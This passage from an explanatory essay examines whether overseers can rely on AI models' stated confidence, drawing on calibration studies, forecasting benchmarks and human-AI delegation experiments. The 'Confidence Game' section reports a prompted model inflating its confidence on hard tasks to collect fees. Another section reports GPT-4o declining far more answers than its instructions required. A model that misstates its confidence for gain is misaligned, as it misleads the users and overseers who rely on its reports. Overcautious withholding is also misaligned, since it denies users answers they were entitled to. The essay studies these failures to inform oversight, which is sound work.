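Under this scheme, a report gives the overseer only a reliable minimum for the AI's credence. A report of 0.9 means that the AI is at least 80% sure, but its credence could be 0.82, so reading the report as "between 85% and 95%" could be wrong. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the overseer can't avoid this by choosing a better approval rule, because any rule that sorts the cases perfectly also gives some AIs a reason to misstate their credence. To set the bar correctly, the overseer also has to know how much the AI values approval relative to accuracy. Nobody can currently look that up for a trained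 language model, and if the overseer underestimates it, the bar will be too low.

### The Confidence Game

Often the overseer can't reward accuracy. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an AI that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it, whether or not the AI succeeds. Only its reputation gives it a reason to be honest.

The game has two rounds. In each, the user has a task worth 1.00. She can do it herself at a cost of 0.50 and be sure to succeed, or pay the AI 0.10 to try. Only the AI learns whether the task is easy, which gives it an 85% chance of success, or hard, which gives it a 15% chance. It then reports either high or low confidence. Delegating is better for the user if the AI's chance of success is above 60%, so she wants to delegate the easy tasks and do the hard ones herself. She finds out whether the AI would have succeeded only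 if she delegates.

The user doesn't know whether her AI is honest or strategic. An honest AI always reports its true chance of success, while a strategic one sends whatever signal earns it the most over the two rounds. She also doesn't know how able the AI is, which determines how often it finds tasks easy. She updates her beliefs about both after each round, so a failure could make her think that the AI is dishonest, that it is less able, or that it was just unlucky.

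Arghal and colleagues prove that there is no equilibrium in which a strategic AI reports honestly. If there were one, the user would believe every high signal and would attribute any failure that followed one to the 15% of easy tasks that fail. Failure would therefore not hurt the AI's reputation, so a strategic AI with a hard task would have a reason to signal high confidence anyway and collect the fee.

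How much a strategic AI exaggerates depends on its reputation. If the user would still trust it after a failure, it always claims high confidence. If one failure would lose her trust, it still always claims high confidence when it cares enough about the present round (in the tested version, when that round has a weight above 0.46). Otherwise it exaggerates only some of the time, just often enough that a failure leaves the user undecided whether to trust it again. An AI can also gain by understating its confidence, because it can't be seen to fail at a task the user does herself, but this happens in equilibrium only if the user thinks honest AIs are a minority.

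In the experiment, Arghal and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, a language model OpenAI released in 2025, play the AI. Their prompt gave it the rules and its true chance of success, and described it as a strategic AI of high ability whose signal need not match the truth. They created 100 situations by varying the user's beliefs and the weight on the first round, and in each they sampled the model 20 times for easy tasks and 20 times for hard ones.

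The model signalled high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks and on 56% of the hard ones, which it would probably fail. The prompt gave it the true chances of success, so poor self-knowledge can't explain this. It exaggerated less than the theory predicts. When the best strategy was to claim high confidence every time, it did so on 72% of hard tasks, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate. Still, when it expected different payoffs from the two signals, it sent the one with the higher expected payoff 95% of the time.

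The model also answered multiple-choice mathematics questions without being told its chances. It answered each question twice, once when asked only for an answer and a confidence, and once inside the game.

| | Asked plainly | Inside the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Share of answers correct | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Share correct when stated confidence was 0.90 or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |
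| Gap in average confidence between correct and incorrect answers | 0.285 | 0.139 |

The third row directly tests a threshold report. An overseer who adopted "at least 90%" would have been slightly overconfident when the model had nothing to gain and badly overconfident when it did. Part of the difference arose because the model got more questions wrong inside the game, and Arghal and colleagues couldn't establish why.

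### What exaggeration costs the user

Arghal and colleagues used the measured signals to calculate how much the user would lose. They define the gains from delegation as what she would earn with a perfectly honest AI minus what she would earn with no AI. A user who takes the signals at face value loses 68% of these gains on average. A user who knows exactly how the AI exaggerates, and responds as well as possible, still suffers 71% of that loss because the signals no longer contain the information she needs.

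A simplified case shows why knowing about the exaggeration doesn't fix it. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, and every AI is strategic and behaves as the model did. Out of 1,000 tasks, it signals high confidence on about 492 easy ones and 280 hard ones. The chance of success after a high signal is then (492 × 0.85 + 280 × 0.15) / 772, or about 60%, which is almost exactly the point where the user is indifferent between delegating and not delegating. If she believes the signals, she does about as well as she would without an AI, and knowing they are exaggerated doesn't help her do better because she can't tell the 492 easy tasks from the 280 hard ones.

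Arghal and colleagues tested only one model, which others have since overtaken. Their prompt described the model as strategic and told it to maximise its payoff, so the experiment shows how the model behaves when given that motive, not whether it would develop one by itself. The results also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Across five versions, the model claimed high confidence on between 56% and 86% of hard tasks, and the headline figure comes from the version with the least exaggeration.

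The 68% figure is also partly theoretical. The user was a set of equations, not a person, and the model chose its signal only for the first round. The calculation assumes that the model would always claim high confidence in the second round, where 66% of the loss occurs. It also assumes that less able AIs exaggerate as much as the able one. In some of the situations, Arghal and colleagues told the model that it had low ability, and it then exaggerated 11 percentage points less often.

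### Does inflation hurt minimums or ranges more?

Inflated confidence can damage both kinds of report, and which it damages more depends on the confidence levels the AI gives the inflated claims. Suppose the overseer fixes the questions in advance and the AI in the record of 1,000 claims starts to exaggerate. It has 200 claims at the 0.05 level, of which 3% are true. The table gives the share of true claims behind each report for three ways of exaggerating.

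| What the AI does | "At least 75%" | "Between 70% and 80%" | "At least 95%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 87.3% | 68.0% | 97.0% |
| Reports 100 of its 0.05 claims as 0.75 | 75.3% | 46.3% | 97.0% |
| Reports 100 of its 0.05 claims as 0.95 | 75.3% | 68.0% | 78.2% |
| Moves half the claims at each lower level up one level | 79.4% | 50.0% | 91.2% |

Bad claims pass the 75% minimum whether the AI reports them as 0.75 or 0.95. The 388 true claims at the top offset the bad ones until about 103 have crossed. If the AI exaggerated on 56% of its 200 worst claims, 112 would cross and the share of true claims would drop to 74%.

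The range excludes the more confident claims that could offset bad ones. Bad claims that land inside it lower its share of true claims by more than 20 percentage points, while those that land above it have no effect on that share. A general upward drift in stated confidence also lowers the share more for the range than for the 75% minimum, because the range loses some of its better claims at the top and gains worse ones at the bottom. The 95% minimum is the most vulnerable to an AI that gives bad claims its highest confidence, because there is no group of more confident claims to offset them.

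An AI's incentives affect which of these patterns an overseer will see. If the AI only needs to meet a known threshold, it has no reason to exaggerate further, so its inflated claims will cluster there, as they do in Lovén and Tarkoma's model. Ranges just above the threshold then become the least reliable. The mathematics test had no stated threshold, and 56% of the model's reports inside the game were exactly 1.0, so reports with the highest minimums would lose the most reliability.

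A record of an AI's past claims can correct for exaggeration only if the AI had the same incentives then as it does now. Someone who tested gpt-oss-120b with plain questions would have learned to read "at least 90%" as about 87%. In the game, where a confident report could earn the model a fee, they should have read it as 74%.

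## How the stated confidence of language models holds up

The model in the Confidence Game earned a fee for sounding sure. In most published tests, a model gains nothing by exaggerating, so the tests show whether an overseer could adopt its stated confidence under these easier conditions.

### Two tests for one record

The tests are the ones the overseer applied to the invented record of 1,000 claims. The test for a minimum is what share of all claims stated at or above that confidence were true, and the test for a range is what share of the claims stated within it were true.

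Most studies report expected calibration error, which summarises the range test. Researchers sort the answers into bands by stated confidence and measure the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. The result doesn't show whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, which matters a great deal for minimums. The table compares the invented record of 1,000 claims (AI 1) with that of an AI whose errors are in the opposite direction (AI 2).

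| Stated confidence | Claims | Share true, AI 1 | Share true, AI 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 97% | 93% |
| 0.75 | 200 | 68% | 82% |
| 0.25 | 200 | 32% | 18% |
| 0.05 | 200 | 3% | 7% |

Both AIs have a calibration error of 0.04, but an overseer can safely adopt "at least 95%" only from AI 1. Some studies publish enough other figures for readers to check whether the stated minimums held.

### Percentages checked against outcomes

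In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues studied the probabilities that models assign to their own answers, and Lin, Hilton and Evans taught a model to express its uncertainty in words. Current models will state a percentage if asked.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert-level questions. A correct answer earned 1 point, declining to answer earned 0, and a wrong answer lost the number of points stated in the prompt. With a penalty of 10, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 10/11, or about 91%. With a penalty of 100, the chance must be above 99%. The table gives averages over penalties of 10 or more for five of the models, with scores scaled so that different penalties are comparable.

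| Model | Average stated confidence | Calibration error | Score when the model decides whether to answer | Score when its stated confidence decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.888 | 0.499 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 0.761 | 0.474 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.670 | 0.580 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 0.935 | 0.816 | −0.790 | −0.369 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.907 | 0.841 | −0.853 | −0.169 |

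For the last column, the researchers counted an answer only if the model's stated confidence was at or above the break-even point. This directly tests the break-even point as a minimum. If a share a of those answers is correct and the penalty is λ, their average score is a − λ(1 − a), which is below zero exactly when a is below the break-even point, λ/(1 + λ). All ten models scored below zero, so each had at least one minimum of 91% or higher that was unsafe to adopt.

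Lower minimums, even "at least 50%", were also unsafe, at least for GPT-4.1-mini. If the model was overconfident in every band, its accuracy was 0.907 − 0.841, or 6.6%. Underconfidence in some bands would make the accuracy higher, but with an average confidence of 0.907, it can't have been above about 25%. The same average means that the model stated at least 50% confidence for at least 81% of the questions. If half of those answers had been correct, its accuracy would have been above 40%, so fewer than half were correct.

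Wang and colleagues conclude from the improvement between the last two columns that models often have useful confidence but don't act on it. The improvement is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of it comes from answering less often, and a model that declined every question would have scored 0, better than either column. A better check is whether accuracy rises as you discard a model's least confident answers. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy, averaged over every amount you might discard, was 53%, compared with about 39% on all questions, assuming it was overconfident throughout. GPT-4.1-mini's average was 4.9%, below its overall accuracy, so its stated confidence didn't help pick out its correct answers.

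Language models can even state higher confidence in fabricated answers than in correct ones. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026), four families of open models (OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral) reported moderate confidence in correct factual answers and high confidence in fabricated ones. When one correct answer and one fabrication were picked at random, the correct one had the higher confidence only about 28% to 36% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. With such a model, accepting only answers rated "at least 90%" instead of "at least 70%" would tend to increase the share of accepted answers that are fabricated.

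That result isn't universal. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models were usually less confident in their hallucinated answers than in their correct ones, though often still very confident. One DeepSeek configuration had nearly the same average confidence in both. An overseer learns almost nothing from a minimum stated by that configuration, because the share of true claims is about the same above the threshold as below it. The size of the error also depends on the subject. In the plain mathematics test that Arghal and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b, "at least 90%" fell only about 3 points short, much less than on Humanity's Last Exam.

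### Intervals for quantities

An overseer can test a model's 90% intervals for quantities by checking what share of them contain the true value, which statisticians call coverage.

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested several small models on 500 estimation questions, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, with answers given as powers of ten. On average, the models' 99% confidence intervals contained the correct answer 65% of the time. Asking GPT-4o-mini for more confidence made almost no difference.

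| Confidence requested | Coverage of the intervals the model stated | Coverage of sets built from its token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

These figures are enough for both tests. At each exact level, coverage falls short by 27 to 36 percentage points. Pooling the three levels to test "at least 90%" gives a share of 62%, which is no better. In the invented record, very confident claims offset weaker ones, but here the claims at 99% are as unreliable as those at 90%, so they can't.

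Coverage fell from 63% to 59% when the model was asked for 95% intervals instead of 90% intervals, so the 95% intervals can't all have contained the 90% intervals for the same questions. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model acts as if it had access to only part of its own probability distribution. If that part holds 65% of the probability, even an interval meant to cover 99% will cover only about 65%. This would explain the plateau, but it would also occur if the model gave much the same interval whatever level you asked for.

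The last column of the table uses the probabilities the model assigned to each possible integer answer. The researchers added integers to a set, starting with the most probable, until their total probability passed the requested level. The resulting sets were much closer to the target, so GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities were a better guide to its uncertainty than the intervals it wrote.

Newer and larger models do better but still fall short of their stated confidence. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) had 11 models forecast 1,000 quantities, such as the silver supply deficit in 2025, with 90% intervals. The models could search about 320,000 news articles published before the outcomes were known. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best coverage, with 79.1% of its intervals containing the true value, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the worst, at 61.5%.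 Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally did better than their predecessors. More reasoning effort raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73%, but GPT-5.1's peaked at medium effort.

All 11 models gave wider intervals, relative to the size of the quantity, when their estimates were further off. The widths therefore partly reflected how hard the questions were, even though the intervals were too narrow overall. *CausalDS* (2026) reports a similar problem in data analysis. On both of its exams, every model's 95% intervals for causal effects contained the true effect less than 95% of the time, though one exam had only seven such tasks per run.

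### Answer only if you are sure enough

An overseer can also tell a model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident, without asking it for a percentage. An answer then works as a threshold report with t = 0.75, and "I don't know" works as a report that the model's confidence is 75% or lower.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose adding such instructions to standard tests. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they list mark answers only as right or wrong, so guessing always has an expected score at least as high as saying "I don't know". They would instead state a threshold t, give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The penalty is 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 at t = 0.9. Answering then has a positive expected score exactly when the model's credence is above t, as in the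 earlier bet that costs t and pays 1.

The proposal calls for "behavioral calibration", in which the model answers if it is at least t confident and otherwise says that it doesn't know. You can test this by comparing accuracy and error rates at different thresholds, so the model doesn't have to state a number. Kalai and colleagues did not run this test.

Later experiments bear on whether models can follow such instructions. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, GPT-4o answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each and got 63.7% right. When it was allowed to decline, it declined 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. The researchers estimated its confidence from its token probabilities, corrected using a separate set of questions. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline at about 77% confidence, but the cut-off was gradual,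 and it answered many questions at lower confidence. You couldn't take an answer to mean "at least 77% sure", because only 69.1% of the answers were right.

The researchers then told the models to answer only if they were more than T% confident, varying T from 0 to 100. As T rose, GPT-4o declined more often and its answers became more accurate, but it was far more cautious than the instruction required. When its confidence was 80%, it declined half the time at a T of 46. The researchers' fitted formula implies that when T is 75, GPT-4o needs about 96% confidence to be as likely to answer as to decline. This caution errs on the safe side for an overseer who wants a minimum level of confidence, but it withholds many answers the model could have given.

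The wording of the instruction also mattered. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B declined fewer than 5% of questions until T reached 80. Another model wrote 20 paraphrases of the prompt, and with 13 of them Gemma declined more than 80% of questions when T was 100.

The models Wang and colleagues tested barely responded to penalties, even when prompted to use their confidence to decide whether to answer. One possible reason is that those models had to work out the break-even confidence from the penalty, while GPT-4o was given the threshold. The two studies used different models and questions, so comparing them can't confirm this. The wording Kalai and colleagues propose includes both the threshold and the penalty.

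### What a guess rate can tell you

Models also guess when nobody tells them how sure to be. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures this on factual questions that a model may decline. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the "hallucination rate" is the share it answers wrongly rather than partially or not at all. In autumn 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in an October 2026 article and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in a November one.

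This is only indirect evidence about minimums, because the model states no confidence and the rate leaves out its correct answers. Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 30. Its rate is 10/40, or 25%, and 86% of its answers are right. Another gets 90 right and 5 wrong, and declines 5. Its rate is 5/10, or 50%, but 95% of its answers are right.

The hallucination rate also depends on how heavily the benchmark penalizes wrong answers. The benchmark's net score is zero when a model has as many wrong answers as right ones, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. A model that answered 100 questions with a 55% chance of being right on each would be following a 50% threshold perfectly, but its hallucination rate would be 100%.

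If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, an overseer can combine it with the other figures to work out what share of a model's answers are right. Gemini 4 Carbon has a score of 54 and a rate of 11%, so it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and about 93% of its answers were right. The same calculation gives about 79% for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Fable 5.1 got the most questions right (68%), but with a score of 46 it must have got 22% wrong, so only about 76% of its answers were right. An overseer who had to rely on an answer with no stated confidence would do best with Gemini 4 Carbon.

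### Does a model know its own confidence?

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* finds weak agreement between stated and internal confidence, as Zhang and colleagues did, and shows how this affects what models do. After each of the four models answered a question, the researchers showed it the answer and asked it to pick one of ten confidence bands. These ratings correlated only weakly (about 0.3 to 0.4) with the corrected token probabilities, and they distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the probabilities did. But each measure helped to predict whether a model would decline a question, even after accounting for the other.

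The researchers also recorded the activity inside Gemma 3 27B just before it answered, which predicted 39% of the variation in its stated ratings and 58% of the variation in its token probabilities. Neither measure added much information beyond the activity itself. They concluded that the ratings and probabilities each reflect only part of a richer internal state. Pushing the activity in the direction linked with low confidence made Gemma decline 66.5% of questions, and the strongest push in the opposite direction cut this to 7%.

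*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) also found that a model's stated numbers carry less information than its token probabilities. The study asked GPT-4o whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Its token probabilities classified 73.3% of the statements correctly. Its stated probabilities classified 67.5% correctly, barely more than the 66% you would get by calling every statement true.

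An overseer who trusts an AI on every question can accept its minimums and refuse its ranges only if the AI may not know its own credences. These results give some reason to doubt that models know their credences, since a model's reports about itself miss part of what drives its answers. They aren't proof, because a model's credence may not be its token probability, and a report can be poor without being uncertain. But whichever measure counts as the credence, a report of "between 60% and 70%" from these models is weak evidence that the credence is in that range.

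### How people use an AI's confidence

Agarwal and colleagues' main experiment tested how people use an AI's confidence when it is calibrated. The researchers sorted GPT-4o's token probabilities into 200 bins and replaced each probability with the share of statements in its bin that were true, so both tests come out well by design. Of the statements scored 0.68 or higher, 81% were true, compared with 57% of those scored between 0.40 and 0.68.

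In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements. They saw the AI's probability, could search the web, and earned more for accurate answers. They got 73.5% right, about the same as the AI alone, but the people and the AI did well on different statements. When the AI's probability was 0.5, people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have done better by following the AI.

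The best policy let the AI decide when it was at least 69% sure that a statement was true or at least 67% sure that it was false, and left the rest to people. Both figures are minimums, one for confidence in the statement and the other for confidence in its negation. A second stage, with new participants, compared this policy with several others.

| Who decides | Share correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
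| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People, told only the average probability for one of three bands | 72.5% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

Nearly all of the benefit of the AI's stated confidence comes from the two thresholds. Once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, telling people its exact probability for the others made no measurable difference. Even when people decided every case, three bands were as useful to them as exact probabilities.

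People did worse than the AI on the cases it was confident about, mainly because they trusted their own information too much. Participants in the first stage were wrong about 16% of the statements they called definitely true and 29% of those they called definitely false. The researchers estimated that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting people's underuse of the AI's probability would add only 0.1. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%.

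The August 2026 version of the paper estimates what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, using the same data on human accuracy. With web search, Sol alone gets 86.4% of the statements right. The best policy would still give people 13.9% of the statements, but this would raise accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, because most of those statements are close to a threshold, where people and the AI do about equally well. Many of Sol's stated probabilities also appear to be rounded, which adds noise around those thresholds.

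### When use differs from the test

An overseer who checks an AI's record and then gives it different work can go wrong in two ways. The first is that the mix of claims can change, as described earlier. This can make minimums such as "at least 90% sure" unreliable, though ranges such as "between 60% and 70%" stay as reliable as they were in the test.

Good ranges protect a stated minimum against changes in the mix of claims. The share of true claims above a threshold is an average of the shares in the bands above it. So if at least 75% of the claims are true in every band from 75% upwards, "at least 75%" will hold however the mix changes. An overseer who expects the mix to change should therefore check the bands even if they plan to use only minimums.

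The AI can also become less accurate at the same stated confidence. This weakens both rules, but accuracy may start far enough above a minimum to stay above it. If accuracy in the invented record fell by 5 percentage points at every level, 82.3% of the claims at 75% or above would still be true. "At least 95%" would fail because the share of its claims that are true would drop from 97% to 92%.

Coverage often falls by much more than 5 points. On *QuantSightBench*, most models' 90% intervals covered more than 80% of the answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of the answers above 100,000, and for several models less than 50%. Coverage was about 86% when models needed one round of searching and 65% when they needed five. Qin and Andriushchenko think that harder questions take more rounds, so the extra searching probably didn't cause the errors. An overseer who tested a model only on easy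 forecasts would still badly overestimate its reliability on hard ones.

Correcting the AI's numbers helps only as long as the new questions resemble those used to make the correction. Epstein and colleagues corrected their models' intervals with conformal prediction. They measured how far the true answers lay outside the intervals on a separate set of questions, then widened every new interval by a margin that would have made the intervals in that set contain the target share of true answers. This brought coverage close to the target at every confidence level. The guarantee requires that the old and new questions be exchangeable, which roughly means that chance alone determines which set a question lands in.

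Even then, the guarantee applies only to average coverage. Suppose 80% of the questions concern small quantities, with 95% coverage, and 20% concern large ones, with 70% coverage. Overall coverage is exactly 90%, but someone who asks only about large quantities gets 70%. Agarwal and colleagues note that a designer can recalibrate an AI when conditions change slowly. That requires knowing how recent claims turned out, which nobody can know yet for a forecast about next year.

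People tend to be slow to notice such changes. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use one simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with a different fixed accuracy for each task. Participants saw no stated confidence and judged the AI's accuracy from its results. For each additional 10 percentage points of accuracy they attributed to the AI at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task they revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as fast as Bayes' rule requires, and they used these estimates to decide how much to rely on the AI.
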